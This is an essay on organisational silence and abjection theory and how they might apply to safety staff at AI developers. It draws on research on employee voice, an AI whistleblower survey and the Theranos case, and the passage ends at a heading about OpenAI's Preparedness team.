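# Organisational silence and the exclusion of dissenting staff at AI developers

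## What silence and abjection mean in the study of organisations

Organisational silence is the widespread withholding of concerns by employees. Researchers in organisation studies, the field that examines how people behave in firms, public services and charities, ask why employees keep these concerns private. Abjection is the casting out of something that belongs to a person or group because it threatens their identity. The idea comes from a separate line of thought that began in psychoanalysis and reached organisation studies much later. Writers on abjection ask what a group does with worries and people that conflict with how it sees itself. Both questions arise at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

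AI developers employ safety staff to find out how a model could cause harm and to make that harm less likely. Some test models before release, for example to see how much a model helps with breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. Others work on alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend, or study the computations inside a model to learn why it behaves as it does. Some write the safety reports that accompany a release, or draft the internal rules that managers use to decide whether to release a model at all. Staff raise a safety concern when they warn that a model, a decision or a practice of their employer could cause serious harm. Anyone in the company can do so, but safety staff are unusual among people who object at work because reporting problems, such as a dangerous test result, is part of their job. A hospital accountant who reports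 fraud by a manager, by contrast, is acting outside the job description. Safety staff are also very well paid, and most can easily find other work.

### Silence, voice, exit and retaliation

An employee is silent, in the sense used here, when they have something to say and withhold it. A researcher who has thought about a release and sees no danger in it is therefore not silent. Silence is organisational when it is widespread rather than confined to one person, for example when most members of a team privately doubt a test result and nobody mentions the doubt at the review meeting. Outsiders find this hard to observe, because a company whose staff hide their worries looks much like one whose staff have none.

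Voice means reporting a problem to people with the power to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Memos to managers and reports to regulators count as voice, but complaining to a friend does not. Exit means leaving the organisation, either instead of objecting or as a way of objecting. Someone who resigns and publishes the reasons uses both.

Retaliation is harm that an employer or colleague does to an employee because the employee raised a concern. Dismissal is the most obvious form, but a poor performance review or removal from a project also counts. Most disputes are about whether the concern was the reason for the harm. A manager may have unrelated reasons for dismissing someone who complained last month, and outsiders seldom see the evidence that would settle the question. Abjection, unlike retaliation, does not require anyone to intend a punishment. Colleagues can find someone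 tiresome, stop inviting that person to meetings, and sincerely believe that they are reacting to a difficult character.

### Kristeva on disgust and the deject

The theory of abjection that most later writers use comes from Julia Kristeva, a psychoanalyst and literary theorist working in France, whose book *Powers of Horror* appeared in French in 1980 and in English in 1982. Kristeva started from bodily disgust. Art History Unstuffed's *Julia Kristeva (1941-)* lists some of her examples, including the skin on milk, fingernail parings, waste and corpses. *States of abjection in managed care*, by the psychotherapist Rosemary Rizq, quotes Kristeva's explanation that the cause is "what disturbs identity, system, order". Danger doesn't explain the disgust, since fingernail parings are harmless, and neither does dirt. A nail paring was recently part of the body and now is not, so it blurs the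 boundary people rely on to know where they end.

Kristeva traced the reaction to infancy. On her account, a baby at first experiences itself as one with its mother and must push her away to become a separate person who can speak. The separation never quite succeeds, and adult disgust repeats it. The sociologist Imogen Tyler (2023), in *Social Abjection, Disposable Lives and the Politics of Disgust*, draws out two features of the argument that mattered when it was later applied to groups. First, the disgusting thing stands in for an older and vaguer fear, so getting rid of it brings only temporary relief. Second, the threat seems to come from outside but comes from within, so people who abject something are throwing out a part of themselves and have to keep doing it.

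Kristeva also called a person in this condition the deject. In the passage that Art History Unstuffed reproduces, the deject is someone "by whom the abject exists", who strays instead of belonging and asks "Where am I?" instead of "Who am I?" Kristeva's deject does much of the separating personally, but in organisation studies the word has come to refer, usually, to someone whom a group places outside its norms. In a company, that is an employee who comes to embody what the organisation rejects. A researcher who withdraws from colleagues in disgust at their decisions would fit Kristeva's description, while one whom colleagues shun would fit the later usage. Observers of a resignation could easily confuse the two.

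Much of this rests on an account of infancy that nobody can check against events in an office. Another objection, from Tyler, is that Kristeva treats a historical matter as a fact about every human mind. Kristeva explained hostility to foreigners in France as a return of the infant's rejection of the mother, and left out the country's colonial past. Tyler kept the concept of abjection but tied it to particular societies, and used it to study disabled people, refugees and poor young people in cities. Tyler also stressed that disgust is social. A person who expresses it expects others to agree, and through repetition a group comes to share a sense of who is disgusting. Unlike the claim about infancy, this one concerns observable behaviour.

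### Butler on recognition

Judith Butler, an American philosopher, extended the idea of abjection from infancy to social norms. *Bodies That Matter* (Butler, 1993) discusses sex and gender, and why people treat some bodies as proper and others as hardly human. A person becomes a "subject", someone others recognise as able to speak and act in their own right, by taking on a society's norms and disowning whatever those norms exclude. This disowning also creates what Butler called "a domain of abject beings". Recognised members of the group depend on these excluded people, because without outsiders the group would have no boundary and there would be nothing to belong to. *Bodies That Matter* calls this a "constitutive outside", which is also inside the subject as its "founding repudiation".

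The chapter *The Psychic Life of Horror* describes abjection as what happens when a self splits off a part that it cannot then acknowledge without questioning what it is. Something similar could happen in a workplace. If a company's staff think of themselves as the careful ones in a careless industry, evidence that their own company is careless is harder for them to accept than evidence that a product is late. The delay is embarrassing, but it doesn't challenge their view of what kind of company they are.

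Butler's later work gives more attention to what norms do for the people who meet them. *Question of Social Transformation*, a chapter of Butler's 2004 book *Undoing Gender*, observes that norms give people a sense of what they have in common only by excluding lives that do not fit. The same book asks what makes a life "livable", which Critical Legal Thinking's *Livability* (2016) explains as a question about the normative conditions a life must meet to count as a life. Kate Kenny's *Beyond ourselves* (2010) puts at the centre of Butler's account the idea that people want recognition, and fear abjection, enough to keep to norms that harm them. This idea connects the theory of abjection to the study of silence, because an employee who has watched colleagues stop taking somebody seriously has a reason to keep quiet that is unrelated to salary and does not depend on a manager's threat.

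Tyler considers the shift from psychoanalytic law to social norms pivotal, because people can change norms, whereas a law of the psyche would hold everywhere and forever. The shift matters for comparing AI developers because, if abjection follows from norms, it should differ between companies with different norms and weaken in a company where the norms change.

Butler's account also has a gap. In *Bodies That Still Matter*, Borg reports a criticism from Ewara's work on Butler's treatment of race, that Butler explains how the "proper" subject comes about but says little about the inner life of those whom that subject casts out. Tyler makes a similar complaint about scholarship on disgust in general, and turns to the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon for descriptions of what it is like to be the object of disgust. Someone studying a workplace therefore needs testimony from people who were pushed out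 as well as from those who stayed, though both kinds are partial.

### Three studies of organisations

Kenny applied Butler's version to a workplace, a small British charity called EWH. Two friends founded it in 2001, after leaving well-paid jobs in information technology, to help poorer regions through the internet. Kenny spent nine months there from April 2004, three days a week at a desk in a converted shed, and went with the team on a six-week research visit to Kenya. Kenny drew on field notes, interviews with each member at the start and end of the study, minutes and emails, picking out the moments when people talked about themselves in relation to the organisation and looking for common themes. The theme that stood out was "ethical living", which covered organic, fair-trade and preferably vegan food, as well as openness and democracy in running the charity.

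Staff felt at home in this, and Kenny takes the warmth seriously, but the same norm also produced outsiders. When a team member, Margaret, brought in a low-calorie sweetener, colleagues spent much of a lunch describing the health risks of the aspartame in it. The packet stayed on the counter for weeks, and people made disparaging remarks about it. Afterwards Margaret was wary about contributing food, "never sure if I am hitting the mark". Emily, a new fundraiser with a heavy workload, ate sandwiches at her desk and skipped the pub. Managers worried that she was not integrating, and she left after five months. Kenny was a target too, when the chairman joked about academic papers in front of the charity's main donor. Kenny was surprised that people found the despised outsider within their own organisation, when a profit-seeking company could have filled that role.

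These hurts are small compared with the unlivable lives in Butler's book, and Emily's departure can be explained simply by a job that suited her badly. Kenny chose EWH because its staff's sense of self was unusually closely tied to the organisation's values, so we cannot infer from this case how common such treatment is. People at EWH constantly argued with their managers and enjoyed it, and one volunteer gave the arguments as a reason for staying. Nobody lost their place for disagreeing about the work. Margaret and Emily got into difficulty because they failed, in trivial ways, to be the kind of person that others at EWH were. An organisation can therefore be rightly proud of its open debate and still cast people out.

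Rizq's *States of Abjection*, published in *Organization Studies* in 2013, draws on Kristeva to examine mental health services in the British National Health Service after a series of management reforms. An edited version later became the chapter already mentioned. Rizq was a psychotherapist and supervisor in one such service, part of a national programme of talking therapies that began in 2008, and the article analyses an episode from that work in which Rizq took part.

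A trainee under Rizq's supervision saw a depressed young woman who wept through most of a session and walked out after 20 minutes. The trainee was worried and consulted a senior colleague. He saw that the patient's questionnaire scores were below the clinical threshold, and told the trainee that there was little need for anxiety and that nobody could hold her accountable if something happened before the next session. The colleague complained to Rizq about "all this anxiety" and contrasted it with the "real requirements" of the service. The following week, the clinical lead asked Rizq to make sure that trainees stopped requesting meetings with therapists like him, because they needed the time to meet their targets.

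In Rizq's reading, the staff of a service for distressed people treated distress itself as the abject and used forms, scores and procedures to keep it at a distance. Isabel Menzies-Lyth had offered an earlier psychoanalytic explanation of such routines. She studied why student nurses were leaving a hospital around 1960, and concluded that strict routines and the habit of referring to patients by number protected nurses from anxiety while making their work less satisfying. On her view, the routines defend against anxiety that the institution has not yet contained. Rizq argued, with Kristeva, that the anxiety can never be completely managed, so the institution must keep opposing it. If the older view is right, better support for staff might end the trouble, in hospitals and elsewhere, whereas on Rizq's view the trouble should return in a new form after each reform.

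One episode is not enough to decide between them, and Rizq admits having already taken a side in the service's quarrel between two schools of therapy. The senior colleague may simply have been busy, as he said, and the clinical lead's instruction is what one would expect from anyone with a target to meet. Even so, a junior member of staff reported a worry about somebody's safety, a colleague answered it with a score below a threshold, and a manager then closed the channel used to report it.

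The third study, by Sørensen (2014), examines collective memory and how a group comes to share a single account of an event. Neither Rizq nor Sørensen studied dissenting employees, and the charity Kenny studied had people who did not fit in but no dissenters in the strict sense. Most of the research applying these ideas to people who speak out is later work by Kenny and colleagues on whistleblowers.

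### "Inhabitable" and "uninhabitable"

Butler wrote of "unlivable" and "uninhabitable" zones of social life, and of a zone of "uninhabitability". Readers who look up abjection in an encyclopedia may instead find that organisations create a "zone of inhabitability" for staff who seem opposed to their norms. That literally means a place where such staff can live, the reverse of what Butler meant, and most likely somebody dropped the prefix. Kenny quotes the phrase correctly and applies it to the moments when colleagues made Margaret, or Kenny, feel like an outsider. The chapter by Rizq contains neither version.

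Butler described uninhabitable zones as "densely populated" by people who lack the status of subjects. Others see these people but do not treat them as full members. By extension, a post in a company is uninhabitable if it exists on the organisation chart, with a title and a salary, but its holder cannot get the recognition needed to do the job. Butler did not have this use in mind. It is a large step from people whom a society refuses to recognise to a job that nobody can hold for long, and the step is justified only if it explains something that simpler explanations, such as a badly designed role or a shortage of money, do not.

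### Three mechanisms and the predictions drawn from them

Taken together, this literature suggests three mechanisms that could operate at an AI developer:

- **Collective instruction**, a term that Sørensen took from the essayist Susan Sontag: after a troubling event, managers and staff teach one another a single accepted account of it, and other accounts fade.
- **The making of a deject**: attention moves from the concern to the person who raised it, until colleagues no longer hear that person as someone who could be right.
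- **The uninhabitable post**: a company keeps a safety role in existence while its holder loses the standing, information or resources that the work requires.

None of these works contains a forecast about AI developers. Kristeva wrote about horror and literature, Butler about gender, and the organisational studies describe a charity, a health service and the workings of memory. Any prediction about OpenAI or Anthropic that uses their ideas is somebody else's inference, and if it fails, the inference may be wrong rather than the theory. A prediction that comes true may also prove little, because safety staff leave companies for better offers, out of exhaustion, and after honest disagreements about strategy. A theory of abjection gains support only from facts that would be unexpected if staff had left for those reasons, such as colleagues discrediting a person whose technical claim they had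 earlier accepted.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the people involved are in different positions. Tyler's subjects are welfare claimants, migrants and residents of poor suburbs, who cannot leave the society that despises them. A safety researcher whose colleagues have stopped listening can often take another well-paid job in the same city, among people who share the researcher's concern. Whether that person has been cast out or has only changed employers depends on how much the first company's recognition mattered, and on what the researcher could still say and do after leaving.

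## Why employees keep safety concerns to themselves

The mainstream explanation of silence at work is that employees say nothing because they expect that speaking up would hurt them or make no difference. If that fully explains events at AI developers, the idea of abjection, which draws on disgust and identity, adds new terms but no further explanation.

### From managers' fears to shared beliefs

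Much of the research builds on a model published in 2000 by Morrison and Milliken, two management professors at New York University. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of their article, starts its explanation with top managers rather than frightened staff. Managers, like most people, find criticism threatening. They avoid it where they can, and when they do hear it, they often ignore it, dismiss it as inaccurate or attack the credibility of whoever raised it. They especially dislike criticism from subordinates, which they see as less accurate, less legitimate and more threatening to their authority than criticism from above.

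Managers in silent organisations also tend to believe, though they rarely say so, that employees look after their own interests and can't be trusted, that top management knows best about anything important, and that agreement is a sign of organisational health and dissent should be avoided. These beliefs give managers little reason to ask staff for their views. Top management therefore makes the decisions, employees have few channels for passing information upwards, and nobody surveys them systematically. Day to day, managers assume that employees who object to a planned change feel personally threatened or have not understood it, and when managers do want an opinion, they usually ask someone likely to agree.

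Staff then interpret this behaviour together. If there are few channels for raising concerns, they conclude that management does not value their opinions. They come to see speaking up as risky or not worth the effort when managers respond to objections with denial or irritation.

These beliefs are often exaggerated. Suppose an employee disagrees with a decision and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues will connect the two events, and as the story spreads, many people may come to believe that the company punishes dissent. A manager who has never punished anyone can therefore end up with a silent team. Top managers may also mistake the silence for agreement. When employees who feel shut out become less committed, their managers take this as confirmation of their low opinion of staff.

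Morrison and Milliken built this argument from earlier research and did not test it as a whole. They did cite a magazine survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

AI developers only partly fit Morrison and Milliken's model. Morrison and Milliken expected more silence in companies with many levels of hierarchy, a top team that has been together for years, and strong competition for shrinking resources. AI developers compete fiercely, but their budgets are growing. Shared beliefs should also form more easily where membership is stable, and staff at AI developers move between employers. But Morrison and Milliken also expected such beliefs to spread among people who resemble one another and depend on one another's work, which describes a team training or testing a single AI model fairly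 well.

A bigger difference is that a manager who commissions a test for dangerous capabilities has asked for negative feedback on that subject. If the model of organisational silence applies to AI developers, the concerns employees withhold should be those outside the commissioned work. A tester might readily report a worrying score but not mention a suspicion that the release date leaves no time to act on any score.

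### What forty employees kept to themselves

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes at a large city university. The interviews lasted 25 to 45 minutes. The interviewees worked in industries including consulting, financial services, pharmaceuticals and advertising, and had been in their current jobs for four years on average.

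Thirty-four of the 40 employees (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they considered important with their bosses. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and just under a quarter said they were not. The rest could speak only to certain people or about certain issues, and most of them could discuss a particular task or project but not wider problems with the organisation. If the argument above is right, safety testers should show the same split.

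Interviewees gave several reasons for silence, often more than one each. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and eleven feared damaging a relationship they relied on. Ten thought speaking up would make no difference. Nine feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion, and eight did not want to upset someone or get them into trouble. The numbers are too small for the ranking to mean much, but the variety of reasons matters for highly paid staff. Another job offer would largely remove the fear of dismissal, although contracts and unvested equity can complicate that. It would help much less if someone expects to be ignored or likes the colleague whose work is at fault.

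An interviewee at an internet consulting firm described a problem that everybody knew about but nobody raised. Many of her colleagues quit without speaking up, because they didn't think it would make a difference.

Later research by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan supports this. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, they ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, and found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. Even a sought-after researcher with plenty of power to negotiate their salary may have none over whether the company releases a model.

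Milliken and colleagues also used their interviews to describe what employees expect to happen to someone labelled a troublemaker. Colleagues hear even a request for clarification from that person as an attempt to stir things up. The person loses credibility and then stops being invited to important discussions. Without information and cooperation, their work suffers, which seems to justify leaving them out. One woman at a consulting firm said she worried less about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family".

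The three researchers called this theory-building speculative because they based it on what people feared, not on events they had observed. It is still the strongest alternative to an abjection account, since it also explains how someone becomes an outcast and assumes only ordinary labelling and a wish to get one's work done. Even the fear of losing recognition, which Kenny put at the centre of Butler's theory, can be treated here as one more risk that an employee weighs.

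The 85% are people who had kept quiet at least once, so the figure does not measure how often employees withhold concerns. The researchers recruited volunteers by telling students that the study was about speaking up, which may have attracted people with a grievance. They expected the opposite bias, reasoning that MBA students like to think of themselves as outspoken. Only eight interviewees mentioned ethical or fairness issues. The most common subject was the competence of a colleague or boss, and nobody in the published quotations had to decide whether to report that a product might cause a catastrophe. Higher stakes give an employee a better reason to speak, but they may also make managers more defensive.

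The sample suits the comparison in one way. It consisted of young professionals adding a business degree to careers in fields such as consulting and finance. Silence was common among them even though many could presumably have found other jobs.

### Rules that nobody tests

Some employees who stay silent don't seem to have decided to, so asking for their reasons may not explain their silence. They may say nothing even when the company has a channel for complaints and a manager who wants to hear them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, investigated such cases in four studies, beginning with interviews in a large corporation and later using a survey to examine how widely the results applied. They concluded that employees hold assumptions about when it is risky or inappropriate to speak to someone in authority, and act on them without checking whether they are true.

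The interviews yielded five rules:

- Criticising a product or procedure offends the manager who is responsible for it.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up is bad for one's career.

Detert and Edmondson thought that people learn such rules early, from parents, teachers and sports coaches, and bring them to work. The rules helped explain who stayed silent even after the researchers accounted for personality, attitudes and workplace conditions.

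The demand for solid data matters particularly at an AI developer. Many safety concerns are about harm that has not happened yet, from a model that nobody fully understands, so employees often cannot prove them. Scientists also respect the professional standard of not making claims without evidence. Whatever their pay, a researcher could keep a well-founded suspicion quiet for months, believing that this was good scientific practice and never thinking of it as silence.

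Knoll, Neves and colleagues have since examined whether colleagues share these rules in a larger study, *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, which surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations. Members of the same team, and of the same organisation, tended to hold similar rules. Shared rules helped to explain people's motives for staying silent, even after the researchers accounted for the manager's openness and the general climate for speaking up. The rules also explained part of the link between an open manager and weaker motives for silence, perhaps because staff revise their rules when they see how their manager reacts.

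The researchers argue that adults can change their rules about speaking up, citing research on people's beliefs about intelligence and relationships. Their own data could not show such change over time, and no study had followed these rules over several years. The researchers also measured motives for silence rather than the number of concerns that people withheld. They read earlier reviews as showing that vulnerability and futility remain the most important reasons for silence, so the untested rules add to Morrison and Milliken's model rather than replace it.

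If new employees bring rules about speaking up from earlier jobs, as Knoll and colleagues suppose, a company's staff can stay silent for reasons its own managers did not cause. AI developers hire from a small group of competitors, so a rule learned at one could spread to several others. A better reporting channel would also probably change little at first, because staff would keep following rules they formed before it existed.

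### When the criticism never takes shape

Both explanations so far concern an employee who has an objection and does not raise it. Drawing on Butler's writing on censorship from the late 1990s, du Plessis (2022) argues in *‘Be a Model, Not a Critic’* that researchers have concentrated too much on the individual's choice and too little on what makes a criticism thinkable.

Butler distinguished explicit from implicit censorship. An explicit ban has to name what it forbids, which keeps the forbidden idea in people's minds and partly defeats the purpose. Implicit censorship works earlier, through norms about what a sensible person could say. Anyone who says something outside those norms risks no longer being seen as worth listening to, so du Plessis calls such statements "impossible speech". Butler borrowed the term "foreclosure" from psychoanalysis for this kind of exclusion. Becoming a recognised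 member of the group involves learning to see the world in a way that leaves the criticism out, so members never form a criticism they would then have to suppress.

The evidence comes from two bestselling self-help books. In Stephen Covey's *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*, employees of a dictatorial boss complain to one another, while one man makes up for the boss's weaknesses by doing more than anyone expects of him. Eventually the boss makes no significant move without his approval. Covey calls the complainers "reactive" and the successful man "proactive". In Rhonda Byrne's *The Secret*, colleagues harass a gay man until he focuses on what he wants instead of on the harassment. They then change departments, quit or leave him alone. In both stories, complaining is a mistake rather than a danger, because the real problem is the complainer's attitude.

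Something similar could plausibly happen at an AI developer. Suppose its staff believe that somebody will build a dangerous technology in any case, and that careful people should therefore build it first. In a meeting, "this test needs another two weeks" would be an ordinary thing to say, but "we should not be building this" would sound like a failure to understand what the company is for, and a committed employee might never think it.

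du Plessis interviewed no employees, so the article cannot show that anybody who reads Covey says less at work. It offers implicit censorship as a supplement to the mainstream explanation and leaves the test to later studies of coaching, management training and staff appraisals. It also draws a sharp contrast with Detert and Edmondson, whose rules concern self-protection and come from individual experience.

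That contrast is weaker than it seems. In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson wrote that people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than as fear, and Knoll and colleagues found that whole teams share the rules. Knoll and colleagues still differ from du Plessis about awareness. They hold that people can state their rules when they think about them, and fail to notice only how much the rules affect what they do. Du Plessis holds that there may be no withheld opinion to discover.

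This makes silence hard to study. An employee who never forms the criticism is not silent in the usual sense, and would truthfully tell an interviewer that they had no concerns. Butler also thought that censorship is never complete, so a defender of the theory could cite an absence of criticism as proof that censorship works and explain away any criticism that does appear as a case where it failed. No evidence from an AI developer could count against the theory unless researchers specify in advance what would.

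### How to tell the explanations apart

One way to test why employees stay silent is to ask them in private what they cannot say at work. Those who have weighed the risks should be able to answer at once. Those who follow untested rules about speaking up should be able to answer after some thought. *What You Still Can't Say at Work*, an expert's column in MIT Sloan Management Review and not a survey, assumes that most people know very well what they can't say. If the cause is implicit censorship, current staff should have little to list, while a newcomer or a visiting specialist should notice an obvious question that nobody has asked.

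Another test is to make speaking up safer and more useful, then see whether reports increase. An anonymous route to the board, like the one current and former staff of AI developers requested in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, would reduce the danger but not the sense of futility, so managers would also have to show that an earlier concern had changed a decision. If employees had been weighing risks and benefits, reports should then increase quickly, and on subjects they had avoided. If they had been following untested rules, reports should increase slowly, as employees watch what happens to the first people who report. If the cause was implicit censorship, reports should hardly increase, because nobody was holding anything back.

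Former employees are a third source of evidence. Someone who stayed silent out of fear will remember being worried while they worked there. Someone subject to implicit censorship would instead describe a concern that became obvious only after a few months among people who talked differently. Memory is unreliable here, since people who resign in protest have reason to believe that they had doubts all along. Messages and notes written at the time would be better evidence than interviews.

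### What staff at AI developers have told researchers

All of these tests require information from inside the companies, and very little is available. The closest thing to a proper survey is one by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry. AIWI developed the questionnaire with Coventry University in England, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover whether employees know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns, and which channels exist. The survey was still open in June 2026, and no results were publicly known by December.

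Even with results, the survey's design would limit what anyone could conclude. Respondents choose to take part, and they do not have to name their employer or answer any particular question. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through trusted routes, asks small questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and checks for contradictory responses. These are reasonable precautions for an anonymous survey, but they do not show how the people who answered differ from the thousands who did not. AIWI also promises to collect no metadata, yet describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the form. An employee worried about being identified might notice this and abandon the survey.

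AIWI has published some findings from earlier interviews with current and former insiders and from an anonymous survey. According to its campaign page *AI Companies*, a large share of insiders did not know of or understand their company's internal system for reporting concerns. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the system was a trap. One former employee said that managers would automatically learn if someone took training on how to report. Another insider found it "uncomfortable to inquire about" the procedures, and a third expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

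These remarks fit the mainstream account closely. The speakers know what they fear, and they fear dismissal less than the slow loss of goodwill that Milliken's interviewees described. But AIWI gives no sample size or percentages, and it used the material to argue that companies should publish their reporting policies. People who agree to talk to an organisation for whistleblowers are probably more worried than their colleagues, although the most frightened may have stayed away. In *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post from the same campaign, AIWI acknowledged that some systems might be working relatively well and that its conversations had given it an "okay" impression of at least one company.

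Studies of the wider technology industry have clearer but less relevant samples. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews with people who worked on ethics at technology companies. For *It's about power* (2023), researchers surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. The participants came from five continents, and some worked for charities or firms outside technology. The most recent study, summarised in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), draws on interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. They could readily name risks, and many described safeguards they wanted but could not put in place. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said they worked in organisations where raising concerns is professionally damaging.

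These engineers had no trouble thinking of criticisms, which is some evidence against implicit censorship, at least in its strong form. However, interview questions about ethics prompt people to think of criticisms, and those who agree to such an interview have probably thought of some before. An engineer may also recognise an unfair automated decision without ever questioning whether the company should build the system.

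Nobody knows what proportion of staff at AI developers have withheld a safety concern, whether that proportion is higher or lower than among Milliken's MBA students, or whether it differs between companies such as Anthropic and Meta. It is also unclear whether staff more often keep quiet because they think speaking up is futile or because they think it is dangerous. This matters because anonymity would reduce the danger but not the futility. The developers could find out most easily, because they have complete staff lists and could pay an outside body to survey a random sample. In 2025 AIWI asked them to publish evidence of this kind, including whether employees know about and trust the reporting system. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

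## How a company settles on one account of a troubling event

Organisational silence keeps managers from hearing about a problem, but some problems are too public to hide. When a model does damage outside the company, or a well-known team loses its leader, the staff soon know about it, though they may disagree at first about how to describe it. Collective instruction is meant to explain how they may later all come to use the same words.

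### From war photographs to organisations

The term comes from Sontag, who was writing about why a few photographs of war become familiar to everybody. In a passage from The New York Review of Books' *the clarity of everything is tragic*, she denies that collective memory exists, because each person's memories are their own and die with them. What people call collective memory is "not a remembering but a stipulating", a decision that an event matters and happened in a certain way. Familiar pictures then fix the story in people's minds.

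On this view, someone who accepts the standard story may still remember the event differently. An eyewitness can disagree with the story for decades and say nothing when others repeat it. Sontag also did not think that instruction always works. According to the London Review of Books' *Regarding the Pain of Others*, she hoped that a picture of suffering might make viewers want to speak or act despite the stipulated story.

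Sørensen brought the term into organisation studies with *Changing the Memory of Suffering* (2014), an article on the "dark side" of organisations, the harm they do and prefer not to look at. Sørensen took an aesthetic approach, interpreting images, and argued that people organise the memory of suffering and can therefore change it. The article doesn't follow a workforce through a crisis or compare what employees said before and after an announcement. Encyclopedia entries on abjection go well beyond the article when they present collective instruction as a corporate strategy for hiding inconvenient matters, with the mission statement as an example.

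Applying Sontag's idea to an AI developer stretches it. She had in mind whole societies, mass death, and stories that last for generations. A safety setback at a company may hurt nobody, and its staff may settle on a description within weeks. Most people who know a famous war photograph did not witness the scene, whereas many employees saw the setback themselves or know someone who did, so they should be harder to instruct. New employees and people in distant departments are closer to Sontag's viewers, because they depend on what others tell them.

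According to the review *Organizational memory*, the storytelling researcher David Boje rejects the comparison of collective memory to a book that people take down and read, and distrusts managers who treat every story told at work as the corporation's property. If Boje is right, employees keep retelling and changing the story of an event among themselves, and the official version is only one of the accounts in circulation.

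### How it would work inside a company

Neither Sontag nor Sørensen set out a sequence of steps. For a company, the idea seems to need five:

1. Something happens that conflicts with how staff see their employer, such as a dangerous test result at a company that prides itself on caution.
2. People describe it in different ways. One tester calls it a near miss, another calls it noise in the data, and a third thinks it should have stopped the release.
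3. Managers choose a description, usually in a memo or a statement to the press.
4. Staff hear and repeat that description in meetings, documents and interviews until it becomes the normal way to refer to the event.
5. The other descriptions drop out of conversation, and eventually a newcomer has no way of knowing that they existed.

A company can settle on one account without anyone lying. Managers have to call an event something, and the description they choose may be the most accurate one. Managers sometimes suppress discussion of an episode on purpose, but people also stop talking about it because a team has moved, a project has ended, or the colleague who used to bring it up has left. An abjection theorist therefore has to show that the descriptions which disappeared were the ones that threatened the company's picture of itself.

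### Theranos

Theranos, a blood-testing company in Silicon Valley, suppressed inconvenient facts. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003, at 19, and promised a device that would run hundreds of tests on a very small blood sample. The device never worked as promised, but investors put in more than $700 million, and the company employed over 800 people at its peak. The *Wall Street Journal* exposed Theranos in 2015, it closed in 2018, and a court later sentenced Holmes to eleven years in prison for fraud. *Despotic Leadership and Ideological Manipulation at Theranos* (Tourish and Willmott, 2023) examines how the company lasted so long.

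Their answer is a kind of control they call hegemonic totalism, in which leaders impose one grand ideal on the staff and use it to justify secrecy and intimidation. At Theranos, the ideal was a revolution in health care. At a meeting in 2014, after a number of resignations, Holmes told employees that she was building a religion and that anyone who didn't believe should leave. Meetings often ended in chants. Holmes and the company's president, Sunny Balwani, quickly fired people who questioned the technology, and the remaining staff called them "the disappeared". Balwani checked the security logs every day to see when employees came and went. Applicants had to sign non-disclosure agreements before their interviews. In a presentation to two potential investors, the company passed off results from commercial blood analysers as results from its own device.

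Tourish and Willmott point out that all this surveillance would have been unnecessary if everybody had believed. Tyler Shultz, one of two employees who became whistleblowers, said that Holmes was a goddess in the carpeted part of the company, while nothing worked in the tiled part, where he was based. Tourish and Willmott suspect that many employees alternated between faith and doubt, or held both at once. They compare them with a greengrocer in an essay by the Czech dissident Václav Havel, who displays a communist slogan in his shop without thinking much about it. The sign shows the authorities that he is dependable. Employees can use the official wording in the same way, so a researcher who only counted words would mistake obedience for belief.

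The two researchers did no interviews. Most of their incidents come from a book by John Carreyrou, the journalist who broke the Theranos story, and much of the rest from a podcast, a documentary and a talk by the two whistleblowers. They find the accounts remarkably consistent, but this is weaker evidence when so many rest on the same few people, looking back after the company's collapse. They also began with categories such as despotism, and picked Theranos because it was extreme. They conjecture that milder versions are common in other firms.

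An important difference between Theranos and AI developers is that AI models work. A technician at Theranos could see the device fail, whereas safety concerns at an AI developer are often about future harm. Fewer facts can therefore contradict the developer's official version, and collective instruction might be easier. On the other hand, outsiders can test an AI model once a company sells access to it, while Theranos never published peer-reviewed evidence for its technology. Holmes also controlled 99.7% of the voting shares at Theranos, so Avie Tevanian, a director who kept asking questions, could do little except resign.

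Tourish and Willmott also explain why the control failed. Employees had interests and loyalties that the company could not override, and many left. Holmes and Balwani could fire people and threaten them with lawsuits, but former employees still talked to the press, and government agencies resisted the company's legal threats. Shultz held out, at a cost of $400,000 in legal bills.

### What to look for at an AI developer

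If collective instruction operates at AI developers, we would expect employees who described a safety setback in different ways in the first few days to describe it in management's words some weeks later. We would also expect their colleagues to have trouble publishing research that contradicts management's account.

Agreement among staff would prove little by itself, because people also come to agree when the facts become clearer or when the legal department asks them to stick to a text. Better evidence would be a well-established fact that disappears from the shared account although nobody has shown it to be wrong. The best way to find such an omission would be to check dated internal messages and to compare the accounts of people who took part in the event with those of people who heard about it later. Outsiders have almost no evidence of this kind and have to rely on public statements,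 press reports and what people say when they leave the company.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

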